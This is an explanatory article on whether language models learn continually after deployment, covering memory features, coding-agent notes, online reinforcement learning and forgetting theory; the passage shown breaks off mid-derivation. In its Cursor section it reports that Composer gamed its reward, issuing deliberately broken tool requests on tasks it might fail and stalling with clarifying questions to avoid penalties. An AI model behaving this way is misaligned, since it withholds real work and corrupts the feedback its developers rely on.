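# Whether language models can learn continually after deployment, and how this differs from reasoning ability

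## What it means for a language model to learn and to reason

Continual learning is the ability to use earlier experience to get better at later tasks while keeping existing abilities. People do this without noticing. A new employee who hears once how the firm files its expenses will usually still file them that way a month later. Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, before releasing them, and a released model usually stays unchanged until its developer replaces it. The same model may still reason its way through a hard mathematics or programming problem that it has never been given before. A model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in the other, though both look like intelligence and people often confuse them.

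### Weights, context and the two routes

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by training on smaller, more specialised sets of examples or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning.

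Running the finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, and a model whose weights are fixed is called a frozen model. Even praise or criticism typed into a chat does not change the weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. The weights can therefore reflect only what existed when the developer gathered the training data. The date at which that data ends is the model's knowledge cutoff.

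The context changes from one use to the next. It is all the text the model can see while it produces an answer, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and its own output so far. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compares the context to working memory. The context has a size limit, which developers measure in tokens (about 3.5 English characters each for Claude). Several models now accept one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly the length of 25 novels.

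Researchers write all this as a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer:

π_θ(y | c, x)

The probability that a language model produces answer y depends on its weights θ, the context c and the task x. (Strictly, the task is part of the context, but writing it separately distinguishes the question from the material that accompanies it.) For a fixed architecture, meaning a fixed layout of units and operations, experience can influence future behaviour in two ways, through the context c or through the weights θ, as Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. If θ does not change, all experience must enter through the input, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) takes as the starting point for its design.

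External memory, such as notes, logs or databases kept outside the model, may look like a third route, but it works through c. Let s stand for everything the surrounding software has stored. When task x arrives, some retrieval procedure R picks out part of the store and puts it into the context, so that

c = R(s, x)

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists parameters (another word for weights), external memory and the context window as three carriers of capability. The list is sensible for an engineer deciding where to store something, but external memory affects the answer only through the context window, so a note that never gets there has no effect, however accurate it is.

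Mirtaheri and colleagues note that a model can use experience placed in its context on the very next task, without training, but old and new experience must fit in the same limited window, and the model has to process it again each time. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, but changing the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

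### Reasoning within a context

Reasoning within a context means working through steps to a conclusion from what the weights and the present context already hold. Current models do much of this in writing. They generate intermediate text, a chain of thought, before they answer. In the notation above, the model first produces intermediate text z and then answers with z in view:

z ~ π_θ(· | c, x), then y ~ π_θ(· | c, x, z)

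The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered that it was a sugar cube and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each clue, and settled on the coffee bean. It needed only the riddle and what was already in its weights, θ. Solving the riddle didn't change θ, and the chain of thought, z, disappears with the session unless some software saves it, so the model has to repeat the search if a user asks the same riddle the next day.

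*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) states that reasoning with a frozen model and a temporary context is not itself continual learning. Such reasoning draws inferences from the information currently available but does not lastingly change the system.

In-context learning makes the boundary between learning and reasoning less clear. *When Context Sticks* (2026) takes its definition from the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, in which a model learns a task from a few demonstrations. The GPT-3 paper describes training as an outer loop that adjusts the model's weights over a broad range of tasks, and in-context learning as an inner loop in which the model adapts to the examples it is given during use, with no change to its weights. Researchers now use the term more widely, for any change in behaviour caused by information in the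 context while the weights stay the same. Mirtaheri and colleagues apply it to an agent (a model that software lets use tools and act over many steps) whose context holds records of its own past attempts.

In-context learning and reasoning overlap when the model has to work out what new information implies. Suppose a user pastes in eight invoices with the firm's cost codes and asks for the code on a ninth. The model has to infer the rule behind the eight codes, which is induction, a form of reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which adapts tests of human cognition to AI, includes a task of this kind under reasoning, in which the model must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. In-context learning and reasoning can also occur largely separately, as when a model solves the coffee bean riddle, which requires no new information, or copies a date format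 from an example, which requires hardly any reasoning.

### Three conditions

Definitions of continual learning differ in wording, but most of them contain the same three requirements. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from sequences of professional assignments, includes all of them: later performance improves, the improvement comes from accumulated experience, and useful earlier abilities survive. It writes a single step of learning as

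(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here e is the experience, U is the procedure that turns it into a change, and the primes mark the weights and the store after the update. If the model is frozen, the result is (θ, s′), because only the store changes. The formula covers both routes. A system can make such an update and still fail any of the three conditions.

The first condition is improvement, which requires more than storage. An assistant that logs every conversation has a changing s, but it fails this condition if the log never makes a later answer better.

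The second condition is that experience must be what raised the model's scores. Scores may also rise over a week because the later tasks were easier, or be high throughout because the model was good to begin with. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by running each system twice over the same tasks, once with access to experience from the earlier tasks (stateful) and once starting afresh on every task (stateless). The difference between the two scores measures what the experience contributed.

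Continual learning differs from neighbouring ideas in requiring a model to keep its earlier abilities as it learns new ones. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that in transfer learning, a model reuses what it has learned for a new task, and it doesn't matter if it gets worse at the old one. The requirement matters because training a network on something new can damage what it could do before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Meinert and colleagues observe that a system can look perfectly stable by making no further updates, but it then gives up its plasticity, the capacity to take in anything new. Any real test therefore has to check old and new abilities together.

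### A correction on Monday

Identifying what has learned in a given case requires distinguishing a model from a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and over 80 official and technical documents, and defines an AI model as a set of trained parameters with their architecture. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs, the configuration that connects them, and any other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. By these definitions, a retrieval database is part of the system but not the model, while a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model, is part of the model.

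Suppose a bookshop's bookkeeper asks an assistant to enter a refund on Monday, and the assistant subtracts the amount from that day's sales. The bookkeeper explains that the shop puts refunds in a separate returns account and dates them to the month of the original sale, so the assistant corrects the entry. On Tuesday, another customer returns a book.

If the model is frozen, its weights have not changed since Monday morning, and if the context contains nothing about the shop's rule, π_θ(y | c, x) gives the old mistake the same probability as before. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this as the ordinary condition of deployed agents, which start from zero when yesterday's request comes back. A longer chain of thought will not help much, because nobody can derive one shop's bookkeeping convention from general accounting. If the assistant can open last year's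 ledger, it may find the pattern there and get the entry right, but that would be reasoning from the context, which it could already do on Monday. The model has still not learned the rule, and the bookkeeper may start pasting it in every morning.

**Saved notes.** Software around the model saves Monday's correction as a line of text and adds it to the context on Tuesday, so the entry comes out right. The system has learned, although the model's weights haven't changed. One way to check this is to swap the model and keep the notes. Tablan and colleagues did so with a set of 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. The agent attempted each task four times. After each failure, it saw the correct sequence of actions once and wrote a "when this, then that" rule into a store. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, average success per attempt rose from about 25% to 40%. The researchers then let each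 of two models read the store that the other had built. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points over its own result without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained nearly 7. The learning was evidently in the store, since it helped a model that hadn't built it. The learning runs measure how well an agent handles repeated requests, like the bookshop's, and are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The researchers work for the company that sells the memory software.

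Notes can fail if the software doesn't save a correction or can't find it later, or if a rule changes but the old note stays in place. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, outdated and low-quality entries come to dominate retrieval results as a memory grows, so the memory also needs a way to discard entries.

**One long conversation.** The bookkeeper never closes the chat, so on Tuesday the correction is still in the context and the assistant applies it by in-context learning. The model is again unchanged. Whether the system has learned depends a little on the definition. Asawa and colleagues count an accumulated context as a form of state, so on their view it has. Sun and colleagues treat the text of a prompt as data passing through the system rather than part of it, so on their view it has not. The learning lasts only as long as the conversation, and a colleague who opens a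 new chat gets the old mistake. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that chat interfaces can run the window on a "first in, first out" basis, in which case Monday's correction is dropped after enough further work. Even text that stays in the window may go unused, because performance can depend strongly on where in a long input the relevant passage sits, as Meinert and colleagues point out.

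Overnight, someone updates the model's weights by fine-tuning it on the correction. On Tuesday the model gets the entry right even though its context is empty. It has learned, at least in the sense that its weights θ now carry the rule. Before this is called continual learning, someone should check whether the model applies the rule to a refund worded differently and still handles ordinary sales as well as it did on Monday. If thousands of firms share the updated model, another firm may find its refunds in the wrong month. An adapter trained for one customer avoids this, because the base model stays the same for everyone else.

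A change to a model's weights can also be temporary. Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is in use, based on the current input or task. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that these methods mostly train for a single input or task, or for a fixed set of them, and then reset. If software adjusted the weights on Monday afternoon and restored them that evening, the model would behave on Tuesday exactly as in the first case. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as continual learning only when the useful changes persist.

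Writers disagree about whether saved notes count as "learning". Transformer reserves the word for changes in the weights, and compares an assistant with a memory feature to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Continual Learning Exam* counts a change to the stored notes as learning in full. Much of this disagreement is about the word, since both sides would predict the same entry in the bookshop's ledger on Tuesday. The substantive question is how much of what a person picks up on the job can be conveyed in written notes.

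### Facts, skills and successor models

The refund rule is a fact about one shop. It fits in a sentence, and a model that already understands bookkeeping can apply it as soon as it appears in the context. The bookkeeper also has skills that are harder to write down, such as untangling a return that involves a gift voucher, a discount and a second-hand book, or knowing which suppliers' paperwork to distrust. Part of a skill may be written as a checklist or a procedure, but some of it may be hard to put into words.

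*Continual Learning Exam* sorts what an agent can carry from one assignment to the next into five kinds, including tool use, choice of strategy, a user's preferences and a profession's conventions. Under long-term memory, Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish remembering corrections, which means applying them later without a reminder, from remembering procedures, which means carrying them out when someone names them. Facts and skills can be lost independently. Meinert and colleagues remark that a model may keep an ability after losing any record of the event that taught it, or keep a record of an event after losing the ability needed to use it. A bookshop assistant, for example, might keep excellent notes on refunds but lose some of the accounting skill needed to apply them.

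Suppose that on Wednesday the developer releases a new model and the shop's assistant switches to it. The new model may well be better at bookkeeping in general, but it will not have learned Monday's correction unless the developer collected that conversation and trained on it. Developers do gather feedback after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how repeated fine-tuning lets capabilities accumulate over successive rounds of training. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* classes this pattern as release cadence rather than continual learning. By the three conditions, that seems right for the deployed assistant, because the improvement comes from the developer's data and decisions and owes little or nothing to the assistant's own experience in the shop. The new model can use the old assistant's notes because they are text, but it generally cannot use an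 adapter trained for the old weights.

If an AI product has improved since last month, the model's weights may have changed during use, the system around a frozen model may have collected better notes, or the company may have replaced the model.

### Strong in one capacity, weak in the other

Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities, each worth ten points, with on-the-spot reasoning and long-term storage of new information as separate items. GPT-5 scored seven on the first and zero on the second. These scores date from 2025, and the developer has since replaced the model. The zero also probably depends partly on what the researchers chose to count, since they treat very long contexts and retrieval from databases as workarounds for missing memory. Even so, the gap between the two scores is a fair picture of a capable model that doesn't retain new information.

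Older and simpler software can often learn without being able to reason. A spam filter, for example, can keep learning for years by updating its word statistics whenever its owner marks a message. The contrast is milder among language models, but Asawa and colleagues found a case of it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a notepad that the model rewrote as it worked through related tasks. Experience closed 18.2% of the gap between the system's stateless score, measured with nothing carried over between tasks, and the maximum. Its final score was still only slightly above the stateless score of a different model, GPT-5.4, covering 3.5% of the distance from that score to the maximum.

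## What deployed models do with experience

The products most people use handle a correction much as the bookshop's note-saving assistant did. As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini store information from earlier conversations and put some of it into the context of later ones. Their developers may also use the conversations to train a later model, but the current model normally stays the same until then.

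### Fixed weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the models behind ChatGPT generate each answer with the weights they learned in training. It describes no step in which a user's question or complaint about a reply changes those weights.

Anthropic's privacy rules imply that conversations reach Claude's weights through separate training runs. According to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who turns off the training setting keeps new and stored chats out of future training runs, but chats that Anthropic has already used stay in the finished models and in any run that has started.

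Memory settings are further evidence that personal information is stored as text outside the model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can open a temporary chat that ignores existing memories, and Google lets Gemini users turn off personalisation from past chats. These controls are simple to build when the information is separate text, but would be much harder to build if it were spread through weights that millions of people share. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* mentions that the company is also testing a way to move memories between Claude and other companies' assistants. Like the bookshop's notes, these memories can move to a different model because they are text.

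### How a chat assistant remembers

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. In the first, from April 2024, the model wrote short notes during conversations, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. It lost whatever it hadn't written down, and many of the notes went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through many past chats and picks out useful details without being told to. A stronger version followed in June 2026. In the notation used earlier, dreaming is part of the update procedure U, and it changes the store s but not the weights θ.

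Besides chats, ChatGPT's memory may draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections for work, hobbies or travel, whereas the older version kept a list of separate facts.

Only some stored information goes into any one conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for it when it is likely to improve the answer, and doesn't search the whole history every time. In one of the company's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, the model gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it has details of the user's camera, housing and flashes from earlier chats, and recommends a particular trigger. The model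 could reason about compatibility in both cases, but in the first it lacked information about the photographer's equipment.

Anthropic has changed when Claude's memory is updated. The older version summarised a user's conversations, refreshed the summary every 24 hours and added it to each new chat outside a project. A correction made on Monday morning could be missing from a chat that afternoon unless the user had explicitly asked Claude to remember it. Since August 2026, Claude has saved separate topics as short files during the conversation, so the next chat can use them, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes. Paying users can also ask Claude to search old conversations, and the software adds relevant passages to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Each project has a separate memory, so a rule stored in one project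 doesn't carry over to another.

Gemini can similarly draw on both saved facts and past chats. Users can type facts into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember something during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. In February 2026, Google extended the use of past chats to free users outside Europe, 9to5Google (2026) reported. Users can ask Gemini whether it used any past chats in an answer.

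A memory that was saved correctly can become wrong later. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore, flew home to California, and later asked for takeaway that was still open. ChatGPT noted that it was 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommended places there. Dreaming should prevent this by changing "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This is harder than storing a fact because the note has to change without the user saying anything new. OpenAI's score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

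A user may also have trouble finding an incorrect entry. ChatGPT's summary page leaves out some of what its memory can draw on, and the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Claude's old memory dropped deleted conversations from its summary, but entries in the new one stay until the user deletes them separately.

Anthropic advertises that correcting a company's old name in one file fixes it in every later conversation. A wrong entry can spread the same way. Claude is set by default not to store health information, so it won't remember a user's gluten allergy for next week's recipes unless the user changes a setting.

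### The notes that coding agents keep

Coding agents need memory for the same reason, and their notes are usually plain text files that a programmer can open. Every session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's guide describes two kinds of file that carry information across sessions. The user writes instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes in a separate folder. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session.

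Claude's own notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, the state of ongoing work, and where to find information outside the project. Claude leaves out anything it could work out by reasoning about the code, such as how the program is organised.

At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. The details are in other files, which Claude opens when it needs them. If the index grows too long, the software warns Claude to shorten it. Claude can still save to it, but the next session won't load the part beyond the limit at the start. The software also stamps many notes with the time of writing, so that Claude and the user can see how old they are. The folder stays on one machine, so a correction Claude saves on a laptop won't help on a desktop.

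A note that reaches the context may still have no effect. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context and may not follow them strictly, especially if they are long or vague. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. For a step that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, waits until a conversation has been idle for some time before writing notes, so that it doesn't summarise unfinished work. The default wait is six hours, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Memories* (2026). A small model then condenses the conversation, and a second step merges the result with earlier notes and writes a summary. Later sessions receive the summary in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. OpenAI advises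 teams to keep rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file and to treat memories only as an aid.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how these stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions. The company's remedy, called dreaming, is a job that developers can run on agents they host with Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that the company announced it on 6 May 2026. The job reads a store together with records of up to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, adds any new patterns it finds, and writes the result to a new store. Taking the latest value works well for a deadline that has moved, but it could let a recent mistake replace a correct older note. The job leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and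 discard the new one.

### From conversations to the next model

Conversations can also affect the weights more slowly, through later training. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic may train on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and also on conversations flagged for safety review and material that users submit as feedback, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Google trains on Gemini chats when the user has turned on the Gemini Apps Activity setting, as BGR reports in *Google Gemini Chats Just Got More Personal*. OpenAI excludes business customers' content by default, so if the bookshop has a business account, OpenAI won't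 normally train on its bookkeeper's corrections.

Training is also poorly suited to passing on one shop's rule. Before training on a chat, Anthropic removes its link to the user's identity and filters or obscures sensitive data. If the bookkeeper's correction were included, the next Claude might become slightly better at handling refunds, but it couldn't identify which shop dates them to the month of the original sale. Facts about one customer therefore belong in the memory store, since training on many people's conversations is better suited to improving general skills.

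### Retraining every few hours

This slower route doesn't have to take months. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company used programmers' responses to these suggestions to retrain the model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

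In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor really used was more complicated, and also took account of a suggestion's size. To raise the average reward J, training follows the policy gradient, which in the notation used earlier is

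∇_θ J(θ) = E[R · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | c, x)]

Here R is the reward for suggestion y, E is an average over many suggestions, and ∇_θ gives the direction in which to change the weights. An update makes suggestions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. The formula holds only when the suggestions come from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

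The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and people used the feature as often as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain would then have come from no longer showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This makes the tool less distracting, but it is a fairly narrow improvement.

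In March 2026 Cursor reported that it keeps training Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands, on its interactions with users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs coding tests and releases the new version if they show that it hasn't become worse. The company also compared versions by giving them to different groups of users, and found modest gains in real work. Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

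Users' reactions also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool requests, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Frequent updates like these also complicate safety testing, because a test result applies to the version tested.

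Cursor's schedule is unusual. Jain contrasts it with most other providers, who release a new named model every few months, and GitHub describes several major updates to a similar edit-suggestion model since its launch. Composer is the closest of these products to continual learning in the weights, because it improves through its own use and its developers check that it keeps earlier abilities. But each version is frozen between updates, and one person's correction is a tiny part of billions of tokens, so a programmer who corrects Composer in the morning has no good reason to expect the afternoon's version to reflect the correction. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to what the bookshop needs.

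### Thompson and Reece on memory

In September 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that learns continuously, and wrote that current large language models don't do this. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) replied the same day, accepting the definition but arguing that memory is now so good that it is "almost indistinguishable from learning". He pointed to his folder of Codex memories, which had reached 7 megabytes of small text files, and to ChatGPT's dreaming.

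Thompson and Reece could both be right, because Thompson's sentence is about models and Reece's evidence is about systems built around them. But the size of the folder is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven megabytes of English is very roughly two million tokens, about as much as the largest context windows can hold. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex puts only a summary into each new session, and the folder also includes recent inputs and supporting evidence from old conversations. How much Codex benefits depends on whether the few relevant lines reach the context when they are needed. Reece's impression that they usually do is some evidence, since he uses the product, but he describes how much information Codex has about his work, which can grow without Codex becoming more skilled at that work.

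Product descriptions are good evidence about the mechanism, and users can check some of it, since anyone with Claude Code can open a note, change a line and see whether the next session goes differently. The descriptions are much weaker evidence about how much performance improves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that task completion at the legal software firm Harvey rose about sixfold in the firm's own tests of agents with dreaming, but gives neither the tasks nor the starting rate. A sixfold rise could be from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. Without a stateless run of the same agent for comparison, the figure can't show how much the memory contributed.

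## What theory says about weights, context and reasoning

An assistant that starts every task afresh can work out some of what it has lost, but not all of it. Suppose the weights stay at θ, the software resets the context to the same standard text c₀ before every task, and h stands for everything that happened in earlier sessions. The probability that the model gives answer y to task x, added up over every chain of thought z it might write on the way, is

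P(y | x, h) = Σ_z π_θ(z | c₀, x) · π_θ(y | c₀, x, z)

The right-hand side does not include the history h. Such an assistant, like the bookshop's frozen assistant on Tuesday, is therefore as likely to repeat an old mistake as it was before, however well it reasons. This follows from logic alone, so it holds for any architecture.

How much this matters depends on what is missing. Suppose 60% of shops date refunds to the day of the return and 40% to the month of the original sale, and the task doesn't show which kind of shop this is. Then no model can be right more than 60% of the time on average, however long it reasons, but one remembered sentence from the bookkeeper would settle the question. Losing a mathematical proof matters less, because the model may be able to derive it again, as with the coffee bean riddle.

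The limit disappears once software puts a record of the experience into the context, because the context c = R(s, x) depends on the store s, which depends on h. Khurram Javed accepts this in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-founded the AI company Oak Lab with him. Javed says that new context changes the model's state, which the model has already learned in training to use for its next prediction. He objects that the weights stay the same.

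A stored record helps only if the software selects it, it fits in the context, and the model uses it. If saving, retrieving and applying a correction each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. The context also has limited capacity. A context of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can hold at most n log₂ V bits, or about 2 megabytes for a million tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. A model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. Neither figure measures useful knowledge, but the difference helps explain why many researchers want to put experience into the weights.

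### Why one update can undo another

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Let L_A be the loss on something the model has already learned and L_B the loss on something new. The gradient ∇L_B points in the direction in which the weights would have to move to make L_B rise fastest, so a training step moves them a small distance η the other way:

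θ′ = θ − η∇L_B

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, use a standard approximation to work out what such a step does to the old material:

L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) = −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B + O(η²)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the step on B then also improves A. When it is negative, the step on B makes A worse. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call these cases transfer and interference in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. The last term, O(η²), covers effects that shrink with the square of the step size.

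A model with only two weights is enough to show interference. It answers y = w·x, multiplying each part of the input by a weight and adding the results. Fact A is that the input (1, 1) should give 1, and the model stores it with w = (0.5, 0.5). Training then fits one new fact with the smallest possible change to the weights. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, explain that gradient descent does exactly this in a linear model with more weights than the current task needs. For a single fact the change is

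w′ = w + (y − w·x) x / ‖x‖²

Fact B is that (1, 0) should give 0. The model outputs 0.5, so the rule moves the weights to (0, 0.5). This corrects the output for B but lowers the output for A from 1 to 0.5. Suppose the model instead learns fact C, that (1, −1) should give 1. It outputs 0, so the rule moves the weights to (1, 0), and the output for A is still 1. Learning C doesn't affect A because their inputs are at right angles, with (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. The inputs for A and B have a nonzero dot product, so any correction to the output for B also changes the output for A.

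The model answers A perfectly at the start, so L_A is at its minimum, ∇L_A is zero, and the dot product of the gradients does not predict the harm. The harm begins in the O(η²) term. If the loss is half the squared error, one small step on B raises L_A from 0 to η²/8. After that step, the answer to A is slightly wrong and ∇L_A is no longer zero, so the first-order term does predict the damage from further steps on B. For facts a model already knows well, the overlap between inputs is therefore a better predictor of harm than the dot product of the gradients.

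Lack of room doesn't cause the forgetting, because the weights (0, 1) would get both A and B right. The model would approach those weights if it practised the two facts in turn. Returning to A after B gives (0.25, 0.75), a second round on B gives (0, 0.75), and each round on B leaves half as much error on A as the previous one did. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear model cycles through T tasks for k steps in total, its average forgetting is at most of order T²/√k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Without repetition, some task sequences cause almost complete forgetting. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, later proved that a random order can prevent this even if no task repeats. Expected forgetting over T tasks is then at most of order 1/T^(1/4), however many weights the model has.

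These proofs assume that the model is linear and that a single set of weights could solve all the tasks. The second assumption fails when a shop changes its refund rule, because no set of weights can satisfy both the old and new rules without a cue to tell them apart. The result on random order also has limited use for a deployed assistant, because developers can't shuffle customers' requests the way they shuffle training data. Problems typical of December, for example, tend to arrive together.

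Similarity between tasks has a complicated effect on forgetting. In the linear setting, Evron and colleagues find that two tasks learned once each interfere most when the angle between them is intermediate. Inputs that point the same way must have compatible answers if one set of weights fits both, and inputs at right angles don't interact. The worst case for a pair of single facts is 45 degrees, the angle between the inputs of A and B. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), however, reports that forgetting of a first image-classification task rose steadily as the last task in the sequence shared fewer classes with it. The two results are compatible because tasks with few classes in common don't necessarily have inputs at right angles. Two sets of photographs with different labels can still rely on many of the same weights. Neither result gives developers a simple rule for predicting which new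 material will do harm.

Giving every new fact its own weights would prevent interference, but it would also prevent transfer because, as Riemer and colleagues point out, examples can help each other only through weights they share. In the two-weight model, learning A from a blank start also moved the answer for (1, 0) from 0 to 0.5, which would have helped if the right answer had been 1. A language model that kept its knowledge of refunds and sales entirely separate would avoid this kind of forgetting, but it would be bad at bookkeeping. The theory gives only the mechanism of forgetting, so experiments are needed to measure how much real language models forget.

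### What a long context costs

Experience in the context doesn't overwrite the weights, but the model has to process it. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, and then mixes their values, giving most weight to the best matches. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so n tokens need

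1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons, which is of order n². Going from 10,000 tokens to a million multiplies the length by 100 and the comparisons by about 10,000. (Other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to n, so attention isn't the main cost of a short prompt.)

To avoid computing old keys and values again for every new token, the software keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Consider an illustrative model, not any particular product, with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (units that each produce their own keys and values), 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs

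2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes

where the first 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. That is about 0.25 MB a token, or about 246 GB for a million tokens, more than the 200 GB of weights in the earlier example. The server can also share one copy of the weights among all its users, but each user's own history needs its own cache.

The bookshop's refund rule might take 40 tokens and about 10 MB of cache. Complete transcripts of a year's work, at 5,000 tokens a day for 250 days, would need over 300 GB. Short notes take far less memory, but someone or something has to decide what to write down before anyone knows which details will matter.

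Several designs reduce the memory and computation required. Grouped-query attention lets many query heads share one set of keys and values. The illustrative model already uses it; with 64 key-value heads instead of 8, its cache would take nearly 2 terabytes. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values, and quantisation stores each number in fewer bytes. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent few thousand, while sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens. Linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Their computation grows only in proportion to n, but new material has to share the same limited space as the old, so interference occurs within the context too.

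### Gradient descent without changing the weights

It is tempting to think of the context as mere storage, and of the weights as the place where real learning happens. A line of theoretical work shows that the distinction isn't so sharp. Suppose the context contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input x. One way is to start a small linear model at w = 0 and take a single gradient step on its average loss (again half the squared error). This gives

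w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so the prediction is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

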